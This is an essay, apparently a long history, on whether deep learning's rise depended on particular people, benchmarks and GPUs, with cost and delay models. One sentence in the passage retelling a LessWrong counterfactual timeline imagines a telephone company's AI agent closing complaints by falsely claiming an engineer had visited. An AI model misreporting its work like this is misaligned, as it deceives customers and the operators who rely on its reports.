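AlexNet beat its closest rival on ImageNet by about 10 percentage points in 2012, a large gap for a contest where the previous year's winner had barely improved on its predecessor. Dotan and Milli argue that the size of deep learning's advantage depended on the test. Other methods often do better when data is scarce. PASCAL VOC, the better-established image contest of the time, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and almost 1.5 million pictures. Dotan and Milli think the 2012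 result persuaded people to judge every method with plentiful data and computing, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

That objection is fair, but it weakened as deep learning went on to do well in language and in learning by trial and reward, on tests that other people had designed.

Money and tools clearly followed the success of neural networks. After they took over computer vision, Facebook and Google released free software that made them much easier to build, and Nvidia began advertising a chip as the fastest for training them. OpenAI found that the computing used in leading training runs had doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. But this feedback would have happened whether or not neural networks were the best method, so it doesn't show whether a different method could have won. Even the QWERTY story is disputed, and the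 economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have called it a myth.

### Could another method have taken the part?

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes the progress of the 2010s to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others could run immediately, and competing on public leaderboards. He thinks these practices would have produced many striking advances with other methods even if deep learning hadn't taken off in 2012, or transformers in 2017.

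In support, he points out that public contests had already brought several older techniques from poor to human-level performance on tasks such as face, fingerprint and voice recognition. He adds that deep learning received thousands of highly paid staff and billions of dollars' worth of computing, and that other methods might also have improved with that much support.

Donoho cites only one specific alternative to AlexNet, an image classifier that was easier to analyze mathematically, from *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019). The classifier begins with a fixed set of untrained filters. It then learns one "dictionary" of visual patterns and describes each part of a picture as a combination of a few of them. The table below gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right label is among a system's five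 best guesses.

| System, as reported by Zarka and colleagues | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Best hand-designed features before neural networks won | 74.3% |
| Fixed filters without the learned dictionary | 65.3% |
| AlexNet, in a later standard version | 79.1% |
| Fixed filters with the learned dictionary | 81.0% |
| ResNet-152, a much deeper network from 2015 | 94.1% |

The alternative does beat AlexNet, as Donoho says, but almost 16 points of its accuracy come from the dictionary, which the system learns by the same gradient method as any other neural network. Zarka and colleagues themselves call it a deep convolutional network. It also appeared seven years after AlexNet, when researchers knew far more about training such systems, and its accuracy was 13 points below that of ResNet-152. It is good evidence that AlexNet's particular design was replaceable, but weak evidence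 that a fundamentally different method could have started the boom, and it doesn't show that the alternative would have kept improving.

Donoho's claim also supports the inevitability view. If other methods would have delivered the same progress, the rise of powerful AI did not depend on Hinton's persistence, and only its form could have been different.

Donoho goes further in his case against Sutton and questions whether the falling price of computing was ever independent of people's ideas. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in the 1960s, breaks a signal into its frequencies. It needs roughly n × log₂(n) steps for a signal of n values instead of n², so a million values take about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Donoho argues that modern communications depended on this and similar algorithms, and that without the products they made possible, customers would not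 have bought enough chips to pay for 40 years of improvement. This is a good argument against assuming that computing gets cheaper by itself. He doesn't show that any one of these ideas was irreplaceable, though, and a trend that rests on many replaceable ideas may still be very dependable.

### A field prepared for a single winner

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) tried to explain why the shift to deep learning was so complete. They interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI, searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches, and estimated how quickly papers on each approach were appearing.

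In their account, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers until the 1980s and did little to check the results, while rival schools had no agreed way to settle their arguments. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, suggested a contest in which teams would transcribe a recording they had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, to everyone's surprise. The statistical system won easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

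Tests of this kind, called benchmarks, spread to other parts of AI, and major venues came to expect a record score before they would accept a paper. For about two decades, support vector machines, decision trees, neural networks and other methods still took turns in fashion, because none could pull far ahead with the data and computers of the time. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on the other methods stayed roughly flat, so the other methods' share of the field shrank.

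Koch and Peterson give two main reasons. When researchers are judged by record scores, their safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. And the companies that now paid for much of the research preferred dependable gains from more data and computing to an uncertain search for something new. By 2022 the US government was spending more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

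Benchmarks seem to have first reduced contingency and later increased it. Before 2012 they made the outcome less dependent on reputation, because a team using an unfashionable method could make the field take notice by getting a better score. Once a method had won, benchmarks made it harder for other methods to catch up, because a new idea usually starts with worse scores.

The publication counts are solid evidence that the field narrowed, but they can't show what the neglected methods would have achieved. The interviews are partly people's memories of events they had a stake in. There is no comparison with a similar field that didn't use benchmarks, so the causal role of benchmarks remains an interpretation.

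Koch and Peterson also claim that other kinds of model could not use graphics chips and larger datasets to the same extent as neural networks. If that is right, equal spending would not have produced equal progress, which counts against Donoho's view. But they offer no measurements, and a proper test would require spending something like Google's budget for neural networks on the methods that lost.

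## The view that the date and order were open but the outcome was not

Whether another method could have replaced deep learning may never be settled, because nobody is likely to spend a budget like Google's on the methods that lost. Many people who write about AI's history set that question aside and assume that someone would have built large neural networks eventually. They argue about how much later that would have been and what else would have existed by then. On this view, the pioneers affected the date and order of events, but not whether deep learning arrived.

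### Two toy models

How much a pioneer can change the date depends on what is holding progress back. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) defended OpenAI, arguing that its useful but fallible products had given the public something concrete to argue about. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, replied that whether OpenAI deserved this credit depended on what sets the pace of AI progress, and described two deliberately oversimplified worlds.

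In a compute-constrained world, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, once the price of computing falls far enough, and nothing else affects the date. A company that trains an impressive language model early brings forward an intermediate product but doesn't change when AGI arrives. The commenter thought OpenAI's work would be purely good in such a world, because researchers would get GPT-3 and GPT-4 to study and everyone else would get a warning.

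In an insight-constrained world, the price of computing doesn't matter, and the field has to take a series of steps roughly one after another. Some steps are ideas, such as the transformer, and others are decisions to try something expensive, such as going from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Taking any step early brings forward everything after it, including AGI. OpenAI would get no credit for warning the public with ChatGPT, since a similar product was coming anyway.

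Both models fit in one formula. Let P be the year when computing becomes cheap enough for AGI, L the year of the first good language model, and S the number of years of further steps needed after that model. AGI then arrives in year

T = max(P, L + S)

Suppose that a company trains the first good language model in year 0, that somebody else would otherwise have done so in year 4, and that the further steps take 15 years.

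| Computing is cheap enough in | AGI with the company | AGI without it | Years brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 19 | 4 |
| Year 17 | Year 17 | Year 19 | 2 |
| Year 25 | Year 25 | Year 25 | 0 |

The first row is the world where progress is limited by insight, and the last is the one where it is limited by compute. In the middle row, the further steps are finished by year 15 because of the company's lead, but computing isn't cheap enough until year 17, so a four-year lead in language models brings AGI forward by only two years.

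The commenter called both models false, because more computing can make up for a weak algorithm and a better algorithm can make up for less computing. But the commenter thought the real world was closer to the insight-constrained model, and guessed that OpenAI had brought ChatGPT-like systems forward by 3 to 7 years. This is a broad use of "insight", since training GPT-3 took money and a willingness to take a risk more than a new idea. That willingness does seem to have been scarce. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that researchers mostly scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 as a huge waste for moderate gains in test scores.

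The limit on progress may also have changed over time. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, said in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that progress around 2011 seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms. He wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big, but after GPT-3 he knew exactly. His recollection is good evidence of what researchers felt they lacked, but weaker evidence of what the field actually lacked, because Krizhevsky was already using graphics chips very effectively in 2011.

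The amount of computing people used is a rougher but less personal check. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the computing used for record-setting models doubled about every 20 months between 1952 and 2009, close to the pace at which computers got cheaper. After 2009 it doubled every seven to nine months. Prices have never fallen that fast, so most of the later growth came from people deciding to spend more. The samples are small, with ten models before 2009 and seven in each of the two later periods, but the change of pace is large.

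The commenter and other readers also discussed the order of events. It isn't obvious that language models had to come before AGI, or that the interval between the two is fixed. The guess in that discussion was that language models come a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and practical enough to drive the development that follows. If so, bringing language models forward would also bring AGI forward by about the same amount.

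### A history without OpenAI or DeepMind

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, which Davidmanheim posted on LessWrong in October 2025, is the fullest attempt to work out such an alternative. He was answering people who blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, for helping to start the race to build it. He imagines a history without that early concern, in which Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, Hinton never becomes worried, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

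In this alternative history, AlexNet still wins the ImageNet competition, but companies take years longer to buy graphics chips in bulk and refit their data centers. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. The transformer still comes out of machine translation, and it spreads because it runs well on parallel hardware. Nobody talks about general intelligence or has yet thought of making the networks ever larger.

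In one alternative history, cloud providers begin selling language models slightly better than GPT-2 in 2021, as another infrastructure service. Customers call them parrots but find them useful. Nobody pays for training on human preferences, the expensive process that made ChatGPT polite, so the models stay blunt and erratic. Hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, using stolen data, but they run out of money. Over the next few years, the big firms quietly begin training larger models themselves.

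Scaling therefore starts in earnest only around 2025. By 2026 companies have models as large as GPT-4 that cost a few million dollars each, compared with a hundred million or more for the originals. In 2027 they spend billions on training with that year's hardware and build systems at the level of an imagined GPT-6, which they use internally while outsiders believe that progress has stalled. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with a forecast of very rapid progress that other writers made for the real world, "with a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending". Safety looks urgent only then, which is probably too late. After earlier accidents, such as a telephone company's AI agent closing complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer had visited, companies had bought monitoring software and carried on.

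As its author says, this is a story, not evidence. He chose each event, so the late, steep finish shows that such a history is imaginable, not that it is likely. The story is useful mainly because it gives specific dates and costs that people can check.

One of those costs looks too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If computing per dollar grows 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, a $100 million training run would cost $26 million to $35 million four years later. Getting down to a few million would take at least about a fivefold further improvement, presumably from better algorithms, in a world with fewer people looking for them. The story also has the Dutch company ASML, whose monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines limits how many chips the world can make, license its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chips are plentiful by the time anyone wants them. That change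 has nothing to do with Yudkowsky or OpenAI, and one reader objected that this history may need more than one departure from the real one.

Another reader guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, the world in 2025 would look much like ours, but with different people and companies in the lead, less attention to the risk of doom, and progress 6 to 12 months behind. Students already learned about the idea of thinking machines in introductory philosophy courses, the chess computer Deep Blue had been front-page news, and Moravec and others had published predictions of when computers would reach human level. Yudkowsky introduced some founders to some investors, but many people were looking for the same opportunities and would have found other partners.

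Davidmanheim replied that people assume technology is predetermined when they should take the alternatives seriously. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals and incentives, would have concentrated on language models. He also cited solar power, which he said the world abandoned for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s, when there was no excitement about it and no market for it.

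Solar power is a better example for the middle view than for strong contingency, since it came back. Its bad decades do count against a lag of only 6 to 12 months, but computing, unlike solar power in those decades, had a huge market that paid for better hardware whether or not AI succeeded. The two guesses also assume somewhat different changes to history. The reader removed two thinkers, while the story also removes three leading AI laboratories, which should cause a longer delay. Neither guess comes with a calculation.

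### How much lost time cheaper computing wins back

Davidmanheim's steep finish depends on a catch-up argument. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, a discovery that comes d years late starts with gᵈ times as much computing for the same money.

Estimates of g agree fairly well. It is about 1.3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) and about 1.38, with a range from 1.26 to 1.51, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the performance per dollar of graphics chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years, which makes g about 1.4. After a five-year delay, the same money would therefore buy roughly four to five times as much computing.

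That sounds like a great deal, but the field was moving much faster. Let G be the yearly growth in the computing that leading models actually use. If budgets in the delayed history start from the same size and grow at the same speed as in the real one, the extra computing is worth

years won back = d × ln g / ln G

The computing used for record-setting models doubled every 8.5 months between 2016 and 2022, so G was about 2.7. The table uses that figure and values of g from 1.3 to 1.4.

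| Delay in the discovery | Extra computing per dollar | Time won back | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3 to 4 months | 8 to 9 months |
| 3 years | 2.2 to 2.7 times | 0.8 to 1.0 years | 2.0 to 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 3.7 to 5.4 times | 1.3 to 1.7 years | 3.3 to 3.7 years |
| 10 years | 14 to 29 times | 2.7 to 3.4 years | 6.6 to 7.3 years |

Cheaper hardware recovers between a quarter and a third of the lost time. It would recover all of it if compute were the only constraint on progress, and none if insight were. By this measure, the field from 2016 to 2022 was constrained more by insight than by compute, as the LessWrong commenter thought, if "insight" includes the willingness to spend.

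The rest of the delay disappears only if spending catches up too. Companies that discover scaling late may be richer or bolder than the real pioneers and raise their budgets faster. Or, if there is a limit to what anyone will spend on a model, the early starters will reach it first and stop there, and the latecomers will match their computing power once they reach it too. The Quiet Timeline depends on the first possibility, because its companies go from models costing a few million dollars to spending billions within about a year. In reality, the cost of training leading models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and at that pace even a hundredfold increase takes more than five years.

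Catching up is even harder if the delay slows hardware progress. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers well, and chips built to handle such numbers improved performance per dollar by as much as ten times on top of the usual trend. Chipmakers would have had much less reason to build them if nobody had been training large networks. After a late discovery, researchers would therefore start with slower chips than the formula implies and wait some years for the specialized ones.

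Ideas cause a similar problem. The 2025 survey of innovations in training and designing AI models found that 9 of the 36 it covered had needed almost no computing to develop. Among the others, the computing used in the experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments whether they need to or not, so this growth doesn't prove that the ideas couldn't have been found with less computing. But even the ideas that needed almost none needed somebody working on the problem. If hardly anyone is, ideas don't accumulate during the delay as computing power does, and researchers have to find them afterwards.

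Some things also take years, however much money is spent. The cost of the hardware in the leading AI supercomputers nearly doubled each year from 2019 to 2025, and the companies gradually learned to build and run the larger machines. A latecomer would have to learn this quickly while competing for chips from factories that nobody had expanded in advance. The argument also fails if computing stops getting cheaper. These problems may be part of why Heninger found no good example of another technology that jumped back to its old trend after an interruption.

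### The points in dispute

Comparing the three views requires knowing how long the substitutes would have taken. That is a question of fact, even where there is little evidence, and the answer matters in seven places.

1. **Graphics chips.** If another cheap parallel chip would have been on sale within a year or two of Nvidia's, the falling price of computing was a dependable cause. A gap of a decade would make the chips a lucky accident.
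2. **The researchers who persisted.** Cheap experiments can rescue an idea only if someone still wants to try it. The question is whether newcomers would have picked up neural networks without Hinton, LeCun and a few others.
3. **The 2012 ImageNet result.** If it came soon after the chips and pictures were ready, price set the date. If those had been lying around for years, the date depended on who was willing to try.
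4. **The transformer.** The choice of design would have mattered little if an LSTM could have produced good language models at a few times the cost, and a great deal if the cost had been a thousand times higher.
5. **The wait for large language models.** A long interval between the first affordable hardware and GPT-3 would count against the view that computing alone set the pace.
6. **OpenAI.** A delay of months without it would mean that rivals were close behind. Several years would favor the middle view, and would be too long for cheaper hardware to make up quickly.
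7. **The order of technologies.** Agents that learn by trial and reward, systems built on hand-written rules, or brain emulation might have come before language models. If one of them was close, the order was open even though some form of powerful AI was coming.

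## Were graphics chips a lucky accident?

Nvidia sold the first CUDA cards to people who wanted better-looking games, and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two later Nvidia cards. How much of this was luck depends on how much faster the cards were than ordinary computers, and on what else a researcher could have bought.

### Why a chip for drawing pixels can train a network

A game redraws the whole screen dozens of times a second, and a program can compute each pixel's color independently. Any one pixel can take a while, as long as the whole picture is ready in time. Chip designers can therefore fill a graphics processing unit, or GPU, with hundreds of simple calculating units that all work at once. CPU designers instead use much of the chip for memory and for circuits that predict the program's next step.

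The neurons in one layer of a network don't have to wait for one another either. Let W be a table of weights with one row for each neuron and one column for each input, and let X be a table with one column for each training example. The sums for every neuron and every example then come from one matrix multiplication:

M = W × X + B

Here B adds a constant to each neuron's sum. Each entry of M depends on one row of W and one column of X, so a GPU can calculate all the entries at the same time, as it would with pixels. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored W and X as images and had a graphics card draw a rectangle whose pixels were the entries of M. The backward sweep of training is also mostly matrix multiplication, with the rows and columns of W swapped.

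The link between the graphics card and the rest of the computer is often the slowest part. Raina, Madhavan and Ng found in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on a card took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5%. Neural networks can largely avoid this delay because their weights can stay on the card during training. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard calculated in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that each number sent to the card leads to about 3N multiplications in a simple network with N neurons in its middle layer. The link stopped limiting the card's speed once N reached about 300, so larger networks gained more.

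They also considered support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods for the card, but rejected them because those methods look up too many numbers in memory. This supports Hooker's point that the hardware favored neural networks. But by 2008, another group had support vector machines running on a graphics card.

### From drawing tricks to CUDA

Oh and Jung's network searched images for text. It had only 30 neurons in each hidden layer and ran about 20 times faster on the graphics card than on a CPU. But they had already trained the network, and most neural networks stayed small because training took so much computation.

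Steinkraus and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits on graphics cards by writing about twenty shaders, the small programs that tell a card how to color a pixel. With 1,000 neurons in the middle layer, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as plain code on a Pentium 4. Intel's own mathematics library ran 2.2 times as fast as the plain code on the same Pentium, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. A card from ATI, Nvidia's main rival, was 7 times as fast as the plain code, but it rounded numbers to 24 bits. The rounding lost the smallest weight changes, and the finished network made about twice as many errors.

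In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) sped up the kind of network LeCun had used. A graphics card made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, while better CPU code alone made it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. That small advantage hardly justified the work of rewriting every calculation as a graphics operation.

Ian Buck, one of Steinkraus's co-authors, had worked on the programming problem as a doctoral student at Stanford. His 2004 dissertation presented Brook, an extension of the C programming language that let people use a GPU without thinking about graphics. Nvidia hired him that year and credits him in its biography as the inventor of CUDA. BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform* cites Brook as a reason not to center the story on one founder, since university researchers had been exploring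 the idea for years. That is fair, because CUDA's main idea didn't depend on Huang, although somebody still had to pay to turn it into a product.

Nvidia (2006) announced CUDA on November 8, 2006, with a C compiler, and claimed it could solve complex problems up to 100 times faster than traditional methods. A public test version came out in February 2007.

### What Nvidia planned and what it didn't

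Nvidia initially aimed the new chips at hardcore gamers, pricing the cards at $599 and $449 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, 2006). Scientists could buy a powerful parallel computer at that price only because gamers were paying for its development.

Still, Nvidia meant to sell to scientists. Nvidia (2007) suggested using CUDA for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modeling. On the podcast Acquired, Huang said the company had been thinking about medical scans and image processing even before CUDA. He didn't have neural networks in mind, but someone else at Nvidia may have, since Buck was already working there when the 2005 experiments came out.

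Huang also put CUDA on every gaming card, when he could have kept it for expensive professional models. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How The Company Survived an “Existential Threat”*, Huang said this raised costs by 50% when the company's gross margin was 35%. On those figures, a card that sold for $100 had cost $65 to make and now cost $97.50, leaving a gross profit of $2.50. In *From Jensen Huang*, a page of excerpts from the same interview, he explains that developers choose platforms many people already own, and that every researcher and student would have a supercomputer within reach. Huang was recalling a gamble that had paid off, and the percentages are probably rounded, but the prices of the cards confirm that he sold CUDA to ordinary consumers.

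Investors disliked the plan. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, though most other companies' shares also fell that year because of the financial crisis. According to Understanding AI, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and board members worried about corporate raiders. In 2009 Hinton told Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy its cards and asked for a free one, but the company refused.

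A more cautious chief executive might well have kept CUDA off the gaming cards. A student in 2011 would then have had to buy an expensive professional model, use a rival's card or go back to programming with shaders. Huang's decision mattered, even though he made it for reasons other than neural networks. By his account, Nvidia was struggling to find computer vision methods that suited CUDA when AlexNet appeared, and the company sought out AI researchers only afterwards. But a platform meant for many unknown uses has a good chance of suiting one of them, so the match with neural networks was less of a coincidence than it looks.

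### How much faster the cards were

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled data, on a GTX 280 graphics card and on a dual-core CPU. The card's greatest speedup, 72.6 times, was on the largest network. It was 13 and 16 times as fast as the CPU on two smaller networks, and about 10 times as fast on a design in which each neuron takes input from only one patch of the image.

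The CPU's poor performance accounts for much of the larger figure. Between the second and third network sizes, the number of weights grew about ninefold. The card took 7.5 times as long, but the CPU took 31 times as long, evidently because of a bottleneck, perhaps in fetching weights from memory, that had not affected it with the smaller networks.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to train plain networks with up to 12 million weights. Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 digits, a record at the time, after 114.5 hours of training with ordinary backpropagation. They reported that the card was 40 times faster than their CPU, so the same run would have taken about six months on the CPU. Their CPU code apparently didn't use the chip's ability to do four calculations at once, since they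 mention this as a possible gain that would still be too small. Allowing for it reduces the card's advantage to about 10 times.

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a recent four-core Intel CPU on 14 common calculations, using code tuned for each. The card was 2.5 times as fast on average, 3.9 times for matrix multiplication and 2.8 times for convolution. The paper attributed earlier claims of 100-fold gains to unfair comparisons, such as carefully tuned GPU code against untuned CPU code. The team worked at Intel, which had an interest in a lower figure because it sold CPUs and had no competitive GPU.

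The blogger mrb objected that Intel had compared a new CPU with a two-year-old graphics card that was two generations behind. According to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, Nvidia replied that few programmers can tune code for several CPU cores as well as Intel had, and that hundreds of applications already ran 10 to 100 times faster on its cards. Nvidia had a stake in the dispute too, but its point about programmers matters for graduate students, who are seldom experts in tuning code.

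Intel's and Raina's results are closer than they look, because Intel's CPU had four cores and Raina's had two, running at almost the same speed. Against Raina's CPU, Intel's speedup of 3.9 times would be roughly 8. A fair estimate of the speedup from a graphics chip in a desktop computer around 2009 is about 10 times, compared with about 1.5 in 2005. The gains for convolutional networks varied more widely. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig measured speedups of 2 to 24 times, depending on the network.

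### The delay for a lab with one computer

Without graphics cards, a lab with one desktop computer would have had to wait for CPUs to become that much faster at the same price. If the card's advantage is A and computing per dollar doubles every h years, the wait is

D = h × log₂(A)

A tenfold advantage equals 3.3 doublings. The doubling time, h, is less certain. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which means it doubled every 1 to 1.5 years. But they also thought that the CPU cores of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010, which implies a doubling time of at most 2.8 years for a single core.

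The second estimate matters because chipmakers could no longer make a single core much faster and were adding more cores instead. Neural network code didn't benefit fully from the extra cores. A second core made Raina's networks 13% to 85% faster, when a perfect gain would have been 100%.

| Time for computing per dollar to double | Delay if cards were 4 times as fast | Delay if 10 times | Delay if 40 times |
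|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.5 years | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 6.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 9.3 years | 14.9 years |

If graphics chips were ten times faster than ordinary processors, and processor speed doubled every 1.5 to 2 years, doing without the chips would have caused a delay of five to seven years. A student who trained a record-breaking network in 2012 would instead have done so between 2017 and 2019. Krizhevsky's delay could have been longer, because he had two cards, both newer than the GTX 280.

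Patient researchers could have shortened the delay that a lack of graphics chips would have caused. A training run that took a week on a graphics card would have taken ten weeks on a CPU. A determined student could have managed that once, but few would have sat through dozens of failed runs at that speed. Researchers could have tested a different setting on each of ten cheap computers, though, since separate experiments don't need to exchange data.

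### What a rich company could do with a cluster

Ten computers training the same neural network are much less than ten times as fast as one. Every training step changes the weights, and the next step needs the new ones, so the machines have to keep sending them to one another. Coates, Huval and colleagues calculated in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) that copying 250 million weights to another machine over an ordinary network connection takes at least 8 seconds, while a graphics card needs only milliseconds to process a picture.

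Suppose that k computers reach a fraction e of their combined speed. The delay then becomes

D = h × log₂(A / (k × e))

or zero if the cluster is already as fast as the card. Ten computers at 50% efficiency are five times as fast as one, so they are still a factor of two behind a card with a tenfold advantage. That is one doubling, or 1.5 to 2 years. Twenty computers at the same efficiency have no delay at all, though keeping the efficiency at 50% gets harder as the cluster grows.

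Google went much further. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, needed three days on Google's 16,000 CPU cores, in 1,000 machines, to train the cat-recognizing network. It had a billion connections and learned from 10 million images. Coates and colleagues then trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three servers with four graphics cards each. (Hooker's version of the story, with four graphics chips in all, makes the contrast sharper than it was.)

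Google used more than 1,300 cores for every card in the later experiment, but the difference in chip speed explains only part of this gap. One of the newer cards multiplied matrices at about 1,080 billion operations a second, about as fast as 46 of the cores in Intel's tests, which each managed about 23.5 billion. The remaining factor of nearly 30 probably came mostly from the difficulty of coordinating a thousand machines.

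Even so, Google had already used CPUs to train a network that a dozen good graphics cards could handle. For a company that rich, lacking graphics cards would have caused almost no delay, provided it wanted to train such a network. That interest can't be taken for granted, because Google's project was not an independent rediscovery of the value of size. Andrew Ng, who co-wrote the 2009 paper about graphics cards with Raina, also worked on Google's network and on the experiment that did the same work with three servers.

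Graphics cards may thus have affected who could do the research more than when it became possible. Without them, deep learning might have started inside one or two companies, with results that other researchers could not check or cheaply reproduce. Computer vision would probably have taken much longer to switch to neural networks.

### Other chips a student might have used

Companies had been making chips for neural networks since the 1980s. Intel's ETANN, released in 1989, held 10,240 weights in analog form, far fewer than the 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster", and one of them had seen several such projects fail. The machines were expensive, unreliable, badly documented and obsolete within a few years, and researchers couldn't share their programs with anyone who didn't own the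 same hardware.

By the delay formula, ordinary processors take about five years to overtake a chip that starts with a tenfold lead, and developing the chip may take two or three of those years. Graphics cards faced the same competition, but gamers kept buying new generations of cards, which could run the old programs.

Engineers can reconfigure programmable logic chips for a particular calculation, which avoids the cost of manufacturing a new design. Oh and Jung considered these chips but found that they were somewhat expensive and required extra design work. A student would have needed hardware engineering skills as well as programming skills to use them.

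The Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba designed, was as affordable as a graphics card. Sony put it in the PlayStation 3 in 2006 and sold the console from $499. The Cell could in theory do about 200 billion simple calculations a second, twice as many as the four-core CPU that Intel tested in 2010. Scientists connected PlayStations into clusters, but programmers had to write code to move data in and out of a tiny memory beside each calculating unit. The console also had only 256 megabytes of main memory, and AlexNet's 60 million weights alone would have filled 240. In 2010 Sony removed the option of installing Linux, which researchers needed to run their own programs. A Cell could probably have trained networks like Cireşan's, but training AlexNet would have been difficult.

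Intel's Larrabee was a planned graphics card with many small CPU cores, and it would have been easier to program. Intel delayed it several times and by June 2010 had turned it into a product for scientific computing, according to Slashdot's *Intel, NVIDIA Take Shots At CPU vs. GPU Performance* (2010). The resulting chip, the Xeon Phi, went on sale at the end of 2012 for about $2,650, too late for the ImageNet contest and at several times the price of a gaming card.

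Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is an excellent chip for neural networks, but it couldn't have started the boom, because a company designs such a chip once it already knows that neural networks work. Google began the project in 2013, when it expected speech recognition to need far more computing than its data centers had. The first version, ready in 2015, could run trained networks but not train them, and Google used it only internally.

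The strongest substitute for Nvidia was ATI, the other big maker of gaming cards. ATI's cards had run neural networks since 2004, and Steinkraus and colleagues expected the next generation to fix the rounding problem. They also noted that card makers had a strong incentive to make their chips more general. AMD bought ATI in 2006 and released its own version of Brook. In 2010, mrb thought AMD's cards were better than Nvidia's for general computing. A student without CUDA could have bought an AMD card for a similar price.

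If Nvidia had never existed, the software would have been worse, and AMD might have invested less without the competition. It seems plausible that a student would have been delayed by one to three years, though nobody has measured how much CUDA's better tools helped. Losing video games would have been much more serious, because Nvidia, AMD, the PlayStation's Cell and Larrabee would all have gone with them. The student would then have faced the five to seven years of waiting for CPUs.

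Nvidia could easily have gone bankrupt in 1997. Huang recalled that the company had about six months of cash left and put a new chip into production without testing a physical prototype. But it already had about thirty competitors, so somebody else would very likely have sold gamers powerful graphics cards.

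## Would neural networks have survived without a few persistent researchers?

Cheap graphics cards could help only if somebody still wanted to train neural networks. By the time the cards went on sale, most researchers had given up on neural networks twice, around 1970 and in the late 1990s. A few people carried on each time, and popular histories often credit them with saving the idea. How much they mattered depends on why the others left and how soon someone else would have taken up the work.

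### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron's output unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Its weights must meet four conditions:

- Neither input on, so it stays silent: 0 ≤ θ
- Only input 1 on, so it fires: w₁ > θ
- Only input 2 on, so it fires: w₂ > θ
- Both on, so it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

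The two middle conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

Rosenblatt's perceptrons were more capable than this, because fixed detectors, each connected to a few points of the picture, fed the output unit. Minsky and Papert proved that the problem remains. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of dark points, at least one detector must be connected to every point. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, the detectors must be connected to more points as the picture grows. An ordinary computer program does both easily by going through the points in turn.

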